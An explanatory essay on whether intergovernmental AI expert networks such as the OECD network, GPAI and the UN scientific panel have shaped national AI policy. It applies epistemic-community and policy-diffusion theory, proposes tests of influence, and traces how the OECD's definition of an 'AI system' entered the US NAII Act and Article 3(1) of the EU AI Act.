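# Have intergovernmental AI expert networks changed national AI policy?

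## The expert networks and what counts as changing policy

An intergovernmental expert network is a standing group of specialists that several governments convene to advise them on policy. The oldest such network for artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathered its first group of AI experts in 2018. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed in 2020. Governments later added the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the science, and the United Nations created its own scientific panel in 2025. None of these bodies can pass laws or spend a ministry's money, so they can change national AI policy only through the officials, ministers and parliaments who receive their advice. Any such influence is hard to trace, partly because some of those officials are also experts in the networks.

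### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is a forum where 38 member countries, most of them rich, compare policies and agree on standards. Its highest body is the Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit with the European Commission. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. According to the notes in the official edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation amounts to a political commitment, and governments that endorse it are expected to "do their best to implement" it.

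Lawyers call this soft law because governments endorse the rules without any legal duty to follow them. The follow-up consists of reports on implementation, which a committee must make to the Council within five years of each revision and at least every ten years after that. For the first report, the OECD (2024) relied on governments' own accounts, mainly a survey that national contact points in 70 jurisdictions fill in twice a year, along with a questionnaire to government delegates.

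The AI Recommendation, better known as the OECD AI Principles, has two halves, the first of which sets out five values. AI should serve inclusive growth, well-being and the environment. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. It should be transparent enough that people know when they are dealing with it and can challenge an output that harms them. It should be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations that build or run it should be accountable for how it works.

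The second half contains five recommendations to governments:

- invest in AI research and development;
- foster the data, computing and other infrastructure that AI needs, with access for all;
- shape a policy environment that lets AI move from the laboratory into use, for instance through controlled trials;
- build skills and prepare workers for changes in the labour market;
- co-operate with other countries, including on technical standards.

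The Principles are loosely worded. Governments should "consider long-term public investment" in research and review their regulations "as appropriate". It is hard to imagine a national AI strategy that would breach either recommendation. A country that funded AI research in 2020 was acting in line with the first one whether or not its officials had read it, so a strategy's agreement with the Principles is very weak evidence that they shaped it.

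Any government, OECD member or not, can become an adherent by endorsing the Principles. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), there were 42 adherents in 2019: the 36 countries that were then members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46. The following May, the OECD (2024) announced a count of 47, which now included the European Union. The OECD's overview page still shows 47, but that figure is out of date. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-member adherents, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). With the 38 members and the EU, that makes 49 adherents.

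The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an "AI system", which the EU then used in its AI Act. In May 2024 it added passages on disinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability, and mechanisms for overriding, repairing or shutting down a system that behaves badly.

### From the expert group to the Council

In May 2018 the OECD's committee for digital policy agreed to form an expert group on AI, known as AIGO, to work out what a set of principles might contain. More than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society took part, meeting four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their final paper into a draft Recommendation and approved it in mid-March. The Council adopted it on 22 May, about eight months after the experts first met.

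That is fast for an international standard, and the membership may help to explain it, since some members were officials who could tell ministries at home what was coming. According to the OECD's list of participants, AIGO's chair was Wonki Min, a vice-minister in Korea's science ministry. Min also chaired the committee the group reported to. Australia's members included two government counsellors.

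The successor body is the OECD.AI Network of Experts, which first met in early 2020 and has several groups working on different topics. Under the terms of reference that the OECD (2024) issued to participants, each member country may nominate up to two experts per group. Four recognised bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also nominate experts, and the group's co-chairs decide whom to invite. Experts serve unpaid for renewable one-year terms. A group meets by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and the minimum commitment is around two and a half hours a month. Co-chairs aim for full consensus but can settle for "rough consensus", which may mean as few as half the participants plus one.

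The groups have no official standing and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name. Their work goes up a chain:

1. An expert group discusses a question and comments on drafts, with OECD staff doing the co-ordination.
2. The Working Party on AI Governance, whose members are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, oversees the work and gives it direction.
3. The Digital Policy Committee, also made up of national delegates, approves reports and proposes any new or revised Recommendation.
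4. The Council adopts it.

(The Working Party, which dates from March 2022, also uses the acronym AIGO. It is easiest to keep "AIGO" for the expert group of 2018–19 and to call the later body the Working Party.)

Governments therefore nominate many of the experts and decide what to do with their advice. According to the OECD's description of the network, its government members are often the people "responsible for coordinating, designing, and implementing national AI strategies". This is a sensible way to get advice to ministries, but it makes influence hard to measure. When an official helps write an OECD paper and then quotes it in a national strategy, the idea may have started at the OECD or in the official's own government.

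### Three other networks

GPAI began on 15 June 2020 with fourteen countries and the EU. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) describes four original expert working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, with support centres in Montréal and Paris. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. It now has 46 member countries plus the EU, and more than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. To join, a country must adhere to the AI Principles, show that it is active in promoting responsible AI, be able to nominate competent experts and pay €20,000 a year. The experts advise a Plenary of member governments, which meets twice a year and endorses policy papers, and a Council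 of ministers, which sits above the Plenary.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It is a scientific assessment, an organised expert review of what is known about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and it recommends no particular policy. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it and leads a writing team of independent researchers. About thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. The report is written for the governments that attend the international AI summits, though other people who work on the subject also read it.

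The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has the widest audience, since it advises all UN member states. The United Nations traces it to the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes forty experts after an open call, the General Assembly appoints them, and they serve in a personal capacity. The Panel's yearly report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the OECD's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes as a forum for governments and others to share practice. Like the Safety Report, the Panel has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it.

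### The line of events, 2016 to 2026

Most of the OECD dates below come from the OECD's own chronology.

- April 2016: G7 ministers for information technology meet in Takamatsu, Japan, where the hosts propose common principles for AI development. The OECD holds a forum on AI later that year.
- 2017: The OECD holds a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies".
- May 2018: The OECD's digital committee agrees to form AIGO.
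- December 2018: Canada and France announce plans for an International Panel on AI, which later becomes GPAI.
- May 2019: The OECD Council adopts the AI Principles. In June the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomes a set of principles drawn from them.
- February 2020: The OECD launches its Network of Experts and the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public database of national AI policies.
- June 2020: GPAI starts work.
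- March 2022: The OECD creates the Working Party on AI Governance.
- November 2023: The Bletchley Park summit leads to the International AI Safety Report. A week later the OECD revises its definition of an AI system.
- May 2024: The OECD revises the Principles. Bengio's team publishes an interim report.
- July 2024: GPAI and the OECD merge their AI work.
- September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
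- January 2025: The first full International AI Safety Report appears.
- August 2025: The General Assembly creates the UN Panel.
- February 2026: The second Safety Report appears, and the General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members. GPAI's ministers meet in New Delhi, and Malta and Saudi Arabia join. The OECD (2026) publishes the method for an index of how far countries have implemented the Principles.
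- April 2026: The UN Panel meets in person for the first time, in Madrid.
- July 2026: The UN Panel releases its preliminary report, and the Global Dialogue holds its first session.
- December 2026: The interactive version of the OECD's index is due around the end of the year.

### What counts as national policy

National policy includes strategies, budgets, statutes, decrees, and the offices that carry them out. It also has to include EU regulations, such as the AI Act. Unlike a directive, which sets a goal that each member state must pass its own statute to reach, a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A company in Lyon must obey it just as it must obey a French statute. National ministers also vote on such laws, jointly with the European Parliament.

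Leaving out the AI Act would be misleading, because 22 of the OECD's 38 members belong to the EU and the Act is the main AI law in all of them. Counting it 27 times, once per member state, would be just as misleading. The EU settled the text in a single negotiation, so any influence an expert network had on it should count once.

### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a changed budget, and people who argue about these networks often have different ends of that range in mind. An invented case helps to separate four levels of influence. An expert network advises governments to keep a public register of the algorithms that welfare offices use, and the government of Varnia, a small country, notices the advice.

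| Level | What it means | In Varnia |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A government cites the body | The national AI strategy mentions the network's advice in a footnote |
| Wording | A government copies its text | A ministry circular repeats the network's definition of a "welfare algorithm" |
| Organisation | A government creates an office or procedure | The digital ministry opens a register with a staff of four |
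| Decision | A rule or budget differs from what it would have been | Parliament bans unregistered systems, and the benefits agency switches off a fraud-scoring tool it would otherwise have kept |

The last cell depends on the words "would otherwise have kept". Suppose Varnia's auditors had already demanded a ban after a scandal over wrongly stopped payments. Parliament would then have passed the same law without the network. A researcher would still find the footnote, the copied definition and the new office, but the network would have had no influence on the decision.

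The levels also need not come in order. An expert might persuade a minister in a private conversation and leave no trace in any document. Copying wording can itself be a decision when that wording determines who must obey a law, so legal definitions deserve close attention.

Most of the evidence the networks offer for their own importance is at the first two levels. In its 2024 review, the OECD noted that Japan had referred to the Principles in major government initiatives, that British and Israeli principles reflected them, and that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on them in strategies or governance frameworks. The review is less helpful at the level of organisation, where its examples of how adherents run AI policy include Britain's Office for AI, which dates from 2018, a year before the Principles existed. The networks also cite one another, which doesn't require any government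 to act. The OECD keeps a list of its own resources that appear in the UN Panel's preliminary report, and *From dialogue to delivery*, written by OECD staff in November 2026, draws on the latest International AI Safety Report.

A citation is weak evidence that advice changed a decision, mainly because a ministry that has already made up its mind gains some respectability by mentioning the OECD and loses nothing. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments whose plans the advice changed cite it, and that 80 per cent of those whose plans it didn't change cite it too. Someone who began at even odds that the advice had changed a government's plans should, after finding a citation, raise that probability only to about 53 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the gap between the two citation rates is probably small for a text as easy to agree with as the AI Principles. The overlap in personnel weakens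 the evidence further, since an official who cites a paper may have helped to write it.

A missing citation also proves little, because governments do not have to say where they got an idea. Much better evidence would be a draft written before the advice arrived that differs from the later text, along with some sign of who asked for the change. Ministries rarely publish such drafts, and the OECD network's terms of reference bar participants from disclosing its discussions.

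## What theory predicts and how influence can be tested

The best-known theory of how experts change government policy comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how governments co-ordinate policy on technical problems that their ministers barely understand. His answer was the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with enough in common to give ministers one coherent account of a problem. The theory gives some idea of which expert groups should have influence and when, so it offers a first check on claims about the AI networks' influence.

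### What an epistemic community shares

Members of an epistemic community may come from different disciplines, but on Haas's definition they have four things in common:

1. Values: principled beliefs that give them a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs: an account, drawn from their own analysis, of what produces a problem and what each possible policy would do about it.
3. Tests of validity: agreed standards for judging what counts as knowledge in their field.
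4. A policy project: common practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably in the belief that people will be better off as a result.

Members of an epistemic community, as Haas defined it, share both values and causal beliefs. He distinguished them from interest groups and social movements, whose members share values but not causal beliefs, and from professions, since economists, for example, may agree on how to analyse an economy but want different things from it. An epistemic community should be distinguishable from a lobby when evidence turns against it. Haas expected its members to withdraw from the debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. Claire Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities*, a 2000 reply to one of Haas's critics, treated causal beliefs and tests of validity as the non-negotiable parts of the definition.

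### From uncertainty to a place in government

Haas started from uncertainty. A government may not know what a policy will do, or the policy's success may depend on choices that other governments have yet to make. Ministers often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy forces them to. They then want someone to interpret the problem for them, not just supply raw data. Officials listen to experts who can do this and begin to give them responsibility. Some of these experts eventually take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. Haas emphasized this last step because people in such posts can keep shaping policy after the crisis has passed.

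He was fairly cautious, noting that earlier studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found only slight and short-lived influence. He also accepted that ministers sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they already want, and that they can blame the experts if it fails. But he thought experts consulted for these reasons might still end up imposing their own aims.

Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected later researchers' findings on when experts succeed. Experts do better on new or complex issues, when they can reach the top decision-makers, and early on, while the terms of the debate are still open. It also helps if their advice fits the norms of existing institutions, if they have respected quantitative data, and if the subject is a natural system such as the atmosphere.

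AI meets perhaps half of these conditions. It was new to most ministries in 2018, and the OECD's experts included officials who handled it in their own governments. But much of AI policy concerns hiring, policing, schools and elections, where data are often poor or disputed. The theory therefore predicts more influence on definitions and agendas than on bans or budgets.

### Do the AI networks qualify?

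Without a survey of what the members believe, any grading against Haas's criteria can only be rough.

| | OECD network | GPAI's experts | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Partly: the AI Principles supply a common text, but a loose one | Partly, for the same reason | Unclear: members serve in a personal capacity, with no counterpart to the Principles |
| Causal beliefs | On some narrow questions, but not on the main risks | On some narrow questions, but not on the main risks | On some narrow questions, but not on the main risks |
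| Tests of validity | Weak: officials, academics, company staff and trade unionists judge evidence differently | Weak, for the same reason | Probably stronger, since its task is to assess research |
| Policy project | Yes: advice on carrying out the Principles | Yes: work on responsible AI | Limited: it may inform policy but not prescribe it |

Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires common practices directed at a problem. A group can have these without recommending a particular law, so the UN Panel's mandate is less of an obstacle to meeting the definition than it seems.

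The main difficulty is establishing that members share causal beliefs. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers and campaigners had formed an epistemic community with "a strong set of shared causal beliefs". Most of the paper's evidence is about joint action, such as an open letter on weapons that select and kill targets without human control, which 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020. But people can sign the same letter for different reasons. One signatory may expect such weapons to misidentify targets, another may expect them to make wars easier to start, and a third may object on principle however well they work. Belfield also acknowledged that other writers doubted whether the community was coherent enough on military AI to repeat what nuclear experts had achieved in arms control.

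Leading AI researchers now openly disagree about whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, takes the possibility seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on the same methods, has dismissed it. They have similar training and standards of proof, so their dispute is largely about cause and effect. The first full Safety Report recorded in 2025 that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

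Haas suggested identifying the members of an epistemic community by checking whether the main variables and equations in their models agree. There are no accepted equations to compare for the largest risks from AI. Haas also observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. Distinguished scientists disagree about whether to halt the training of the most capable systems, so his theory gives little reason to expect experts to move governments as a single body on that question.

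Partial agreement may still be enough for some purposes. AI experts agree on many narrower points, such as that a system trained on skewed hiring records can reproduce the skew. Emanuel Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American experts who helped create nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against their rivals. They could not test their main ideas, which concerned wars that had never happened. According to Cross, policymakers treated the theory as proven anyway. AI experts might likewise form several small epistemic communities, on measuring bias or testing systems for dangerous abilities, while still disagreeing strongly about what AI will eventually do.

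### The critics and Cross's reply

Two critics, David Toke and Ronald Krebs, thought that researchers had overrated experts' influence by taking their access to decision-makers for granted. In Cross's summary of their objections, other groups may compete for a minister's attention and argue more convincingly. Toke added that governments may know more than experts about handling a crisis. Krebs suspected that experts might serve their own careers or reflect their countries' strategic interests. He accepted that experts could dominate decisions about technical details, such as the effects of pollution, but doubted that leaders learned about the basic issues of international politics from them.

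The point about access is a weak objection to the OECD network because so many of its members are officials. But their presence makes the worry about interests more serious, because an official who sits in an expert group as an AI specialist still answers to a ministry.

In a commentary in the same special issue as Haas, James Sebenius objected that experts must bargain like everyone else. They start with a natural coalition of people who agree with them and have to turn it into a winning one. If so, a government's decision may reflect the allies the experts found more than the knowledge they brought. Dunlop agreed that the theory did not adequately explain how experts deal with other groups.

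Governments can also select experts to justify decisions they have already made. Dunlop (2011), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, calls such groups "governmental" communities and distinguishes them from those that form in universities and laboratories. One of her examples is the Delors Committee, which worked out how to achieve a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. Her research on growth hormones in cattle found that expert communities in the EU and the United States interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, and that each side's government used its experts to defend its policy.

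Governments convened all the AI networks, so this objection applies to each of them. How much it matters depends on what governments had decided before the experts met. In 2018 the OECD's digital committee had already decided to explore a set of AI principles, but the experts had some room to choose what went into them. Any influence the experts had was probably on the content of the principles rather than on the decision to have them.

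Cross replied that whether the members come to act as a group in their own right matters far more than who convened them, and that advisers inside government may even have better access. Cross gives the example of senior military officials who represent their countries in Brussels. When their governments send firm instructions that go against the group's consensus, some officials stay away and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

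Cross's main hypothesis is that cohesive groups are more persuasive, and she proposes four signs of cohesion: demanding selection and training, frequent and good meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. The OECD network looks weak on at least the second, because a group's video calls total only ten to thirteen hours a year, which gives members little time to get to know one another. The UN Panel has a better chance of becoming cohesive because it has only forty members and has met in person. Expertise alone does not make a group an epistemic community, however. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) examined the European Defence Agency and the EU's intelligence analysis centre and concluded that neither was one, although high-level security experts staffed both.

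Cross also disagreed with Haas about crises. She argued that uncertainty is nearly constant in international affairs, so experts can shift policy gradually at any time, and more uncertainty doesn't necessarily give them more influence. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can no longer rely on crises to decide where to look for influence. Testing whether cohesion matters is similarly hard if researchers judge cohesion after they know which experts prevailed, so they would need to measure it beforehand.

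The theory also has less support than its many citations suggest. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books that had cited Haas's article by 2011, but few of them used his four criteria to identify an epistemic community. Most used the term for any group of experts who give policy advice.

### Other reasons why policies look alike

If forty governments all promise trustworthy AI, they may have decided to do so independently, or some may have copied the promise from a common source. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) introduces the same problem with an example from 1889, when the statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper that compared marriage customs across many tribes. Galton wanted to know whether the tribes had arrived at their customs independently, since some might have copied them.

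Governments can adopt similar policies without any contact with one another. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 put general-purpose AI in front of every government at about the same time, and many would have responded without any international advice. Similar responses to a common cause can easily be mistaken for the spread of an idea. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared a model in which governments learn from one another with a model in which each learns only from its own experience. The results were so similar, they argued, that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

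Where governments do affect one another, Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett (2007), in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, distinguish four theories of how. In one, governments learn what works. In another, expert communities and international organisations define what a proper modern state should do, and governments follow. The remaining two are competition for investment and exports, and coercion by powerful states or lenders. Each could produce an AI strategy that resembles its neighbours':

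- Learning is how expert advice would work at its best, but a ministry can also learn by telephoning another ministry, with no expert network involved.
- Imitation means adopting a policy because, as Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) put it, peers value it highly or it provides legitimacy. An OECD endorsement may be what makes a policy respectable. The OECD would then have mattered, but its experts need not have persuaded anyone that the policy works.
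- Competition gives every government a reason to promise research money, computing power and light regulation, in case AI companies go elsewhere.
- Pressure is plainest in countries that hope to join the EU. They have to adopt EU law, the AI Act included, whatever an expert group advises. (Gilardi would rather not call this diffusion, because the influence runs downwards and not between equals.)

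In the AI networks, officials might also write an international text and then cite it at home. Haas noted that senior officials could use international channels to spread their own view of the national interest. Korea is a possible case because its vice-minister, Wonki Min, chaired AIGO and the country later drew on the Principles. Comparing the finished documents cannot show which way the ideas travelled.

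### Five tests of influence

Researchers usually choose between such explanations by process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how a government reached a decision. Haas called the techniques "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher identifies the experts, establishes what they believed, follows what they did, and looks for credible alternatives that their influence ruled out. Haas also recommended comparing countries where the experts were active with those where they were not, and looking at policy before and after their involvement.

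This advice and the rival explanations suggest five tests. Varnia, the invented country whose digital ministry opened a register of welfare algorithms, can illustrate them.

1. Timing: the advice must have reached the government before it settled its position. Failure is decisive, as with Britain's Office for AI, which is older than the Principles. Success proves little, because nearly every AI policy since 2019 has come after some OECD paper or other.
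2. Wording: the text should match in ways that chance and common usage don't explain. If Varnia's circular promises "transparency", that is no evidence at all. If it copies an odd list of exemptions from the network's report, including a mistake, somebody in the ministry had the report open.
3. Channel: there should be a person or document that carried the advice to whoever held the pen. Meeting records and interviews can show this, and they may also show that the advice began in Varnia. It helps to ask who wrote the network's text as well. Demortain (2017) points out that international bureaucracies employ experts and shape knowledge themselves, so apparent influence by the OECD network may really be influence by OECD staff.
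4. Cost to the government: advice that a government would rather not have taken is better evidence than advice that suited it. If the Varnian benefits agency gave up a fraud-scoring tool that saved it money, it was probably not just looking for a respectable footnote.
5. The counterfactual: there must be good reason to think the government would otherwise have done something different. Earlier drafts, rejected options and the choices of similar countries outside the network all help.

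Matching wording is better evidence of influence for some texts than for others. Gilardi reports that the political scientist Kurt Weyland distinguishes principles, which give a general direction, from models, which set out one specific way of doing things. Chile's pension privatisation was a model that other countries could adopt without much change. A principle such as universal health coverage leads to different reforms in different places. The OECD AI Principles are mostly principles in this sense, so they could influence national policy and still leave few matching sentences in it. A legal definition is much easier to trace from one document to another.

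The counterfactual test is the one researchers most often struggle to meet. Miloslav Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, studied UN talks on space debris. To find influence, the study required that the participants were an epistemic community, that the problem caused uncertainty, that the experts got it onto the agenda, and that the final decision matched their interests. Machoň concluded that experts had influenced the UN's guidelines. But a decision can match what experts want because governments wanted it too. That may have happened here, since some of the experts worked through a committee of national space agencies.

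Comparing adherents with other countries is even harder for AI policy. So many governments have endorsed the Principles or welcomed the G20's version that few large countries are left as a comparison group, and officials anywhere can read the texts online. Comparing successive drafts within a single country is usually a better way to test for influence.

The tests also overlap. An official who copies a paragraph will often cite its source, so the citation and the matching words may both result from the same act. Counting them as independent evidence would overstate the case for influence.

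A small calculation shows how much a match in wording is worth. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at the text, a researcher gives a probability of 0.3 that an expert body changed a government's decision on some rule. If the body did change it, the rule matches the body's wording with probability 0.9. If it didn't, there is still a 0.3 probability of a match, perhaps because the government copied a neighbour that had copied the body. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

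(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.56

In a hundred such cases, 27 of the 30 governments that the body influenced would show matching wording, and so would 21 of the 70 that it didn't influence. A match therefore raises the probability of influence from 30 to 56 per cent. A citation would probably raise it much less, but 56 per cent is still only slightly above even.

The probability that the body mattered depends heavily on how likely a match would be without its influence. If an official from the same ministry had drafted the body's text, the chance of a match without influence might be 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the probability that the body mattered would fall to about 0.33, barely above the starting point. If instead an earlier national draft had used different wording, and only one in twenty governments would have switched to the body's wording without its influence,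 the probability that the body mattered would rise to about 0.89.

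## How the OECD's definition of an AI system entered law

The OECD AI Principles' effect on law is easiest to trace through their definition of an "AI system". Legislators in the United States, the EU and several other places have adopted some version of it. The EU's drafts are also public, so readers can see what negotiators had written before they turned to the OECD.

### The wording, clause by clause

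The OECD Council adopted the definition in May 2019 and revised it on 8 November 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024 with its own definition in Article 3(1). *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) traces the Act's definition through its drafts.

| Element | OECD 2019 | Commission draft 2021 | OECD 2023 | Article 3(1), 2024 |
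|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "software" built with a technique listed in an annex | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Same as OECD 2019 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Operation | Can "make" outputs | Can "generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD 2023 |
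| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three, plus content | The same three, plus content | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "influencing the environments they interact with" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Absent | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Same as OECD 2019 |
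| Adaptiveness | Absent | Absent | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The first sentence of the revised OECD definition has 33 words after "An AI system is". Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act contains all 33 in the same order, interrupted only by an insertion about autonomy and adaptiveness. The match is too close to be accidental. The insertion also includes "designed to operate", a phrase from the OECD's 2019 definition that the OECD had dropped by 2023.

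*What is AI?*, a 2024 article on the OECD's website, explains some of the revised terms with examples. An objective is explicit when a developer encodes it directly, as in many game-playing programs. It is implicit when the system learns it from training data, or when a developer encodes a rule without stating its purpose. A driving program may have a rule to stop at red lights, for instance, without any statement that the aim is to avoid accidents. "Infers" covers both producing an answer to a user's question and the earlier stage in which developers derive a model from data. An adaptive system keeps changing after release, like a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice.

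The definition in the Commission's 2021 draft already drew partly on the OECD's. It had the same clause on objectives and the same three outputs, and added "content" as a fourth. The Commission could have used a definition from its own expert group, which in 2018 had described AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour", but it chose wording much closer to the OECD's, which avoids the word "intelligent".

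The big difference was the annex. It listed three groups of techniques, and software had to use at least one of them to count as AI:

- machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply specialists' knowledge;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

### What Congress took from the experts

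The US Congress put the 2019 definition into a statute before the Commission published its draft. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, repeats the first sentence of the OECD's definition almost exactly. It omits the sentence on autonomy and adds that an AI system perceives its environment, abstracts what it perceives into models, and uses "model inference to formulate options for information or action".

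Trincado Castán points out that those functions come from a paper by AIGO, the OECD's expert group of 2018–19. The OECD Council had left them out of the Principles, so someone must have worked from the experts' paper or from a document that quoted it. This is the clearest sign in these laws of influence by the experts themselves, rather than by the governments that adopted their advice.

Congress also had its own definitions of AI already. A 2018 defence act contained five, one of which was a system "designed to think or act like a human". That makes its later use of the OECD's definition stronger evidence of influence than if it had had none of its own.

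Congress did make a substantive change. The experts' paper allowed for models that people build by hand, but the Act refers only to analysis "in an automated manner". Read strictly, that excludes an expert system whose rules were written by doctors. The change has probably made little difference, because the Act mainly co-ordinates federal research and puts few duties on anyone outside government. Joe Biden and Donald Trump later used the definition more widely, in six executive orders between them from 2023 to 2025, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the American policy programme Aspen Digital.

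### Who moved the EU text, and why

The Commission's annex drew criticism from two sides. Companies complained that the third group would cover almost any program, since ordinary software also uses statistics and search. Others wanted the law to cover ordinary software, because a crude program can refuse someone a loan as unfairly as a sophisticated one. Some suggested calling the law a "Software Act".

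The Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, and the European Parliament had to agree on the final text. The ministers settled their position in late 2022. They deleted the annex but named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. They also required that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, warned that this wording could confine the Act to machine learning and similar methods.

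Parliament was divided over how broad the definition should be. In March 2022 a draft opinion for its legal affairs committee proposed a definition based on automated learning, which was even narrower than the ministers' later one. *EU Adopts OECD Definition for AI in AI Act* (2023), a news digest, attributed the narrow view to the conservative European People's Party and the broad one to left-to-centre members. In March 2023 Parliament's negotiators settled on a definition close to the OECD's. Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reported that several political groups and sectoral organisations had asked for the alignment. Parliament adopted the text that June.

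The OECD's wording may have appealed because each side could see it as a win. *Highlights from the Past Weeks*, a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco, presented Parliament's text as narrower than the Commission's. Trincado Castán thought Parliament's text might still be broad enough to over-regulate conventional software.

In a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, Parliament called for aligning the definition with the work of international organisations. The enacted version, Recital 12 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*), gives the reasons as legal certainty, international convergence, wide acceptance and flexibility as the technology changes.

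These are mostly reasons for using the same definition as everyone else, and they don't depend on the OECD's experts understanding AI better than anyone in Brussels. If Parliament had wanted only a common standard, a slightly worse definition with the same number of endorsements would have worked nearly as well. In diffusion theory's terms, this is closer to imitation than to learning. The companies that lobbied for alignment also had a commercial interest in meeting one definition instead of several.

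Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023), a law firm's note from late September, reported that there was still no agreement on the Act's definition of an AI system. The OECD Council adopted its revised definition on 8 November, and EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the whole Act on 9 December. The compliance company iubenda says on its blog that the EU had received the revised wording in mid-October, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for a date. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official account of the legislation, describes the Act's final definition as aligned with the OECD's revised one.

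### Influence in both directions

The OECD had also been following the EU's work. It said its 2023 update would foster alignment with rules then being drafted in the EU and Japan. Trincado Castán shows that most of the new words had already appeared in the EU's drafts. "Content" was in the Commission's text of 2021, "infers" was in the ministers' text of 2022, and "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical" environments were in Parliament's text of 2023. When the EU adopted the revised OECD definition, it was therefore largely readopting wording from its own drafts.

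The OECD did not necessarily copy the EU. AIGO's 2019 paper and the US Act both referred to "model inference" well before EU ministers wrote "infers" into their draft. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, explained the idea of implicit objectives in a 2021 submission to the Commission. Its founder, Stuart Russell, later helped to explain the revised definition on the OECD's website, so a researcher may have carried the idea to both the Commission and the OECD.

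The European Parliament's negotiators meant to align their definition with the OECD's, and Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* called their March 2023 wording "effectively" the OECD's. Yet Parliament's wording contained "explicit or implicit" and "physical" eight months before the OECD adopted either. The published drafts don't show whether the negotiators came up with those terms themselves or had seen the OECD's work in progress.

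Most OECD members also belong to the EU. The 2023 definition may be most accurately described as a joint draft that the EU and OECD governments wrote in both bodies at the same time.

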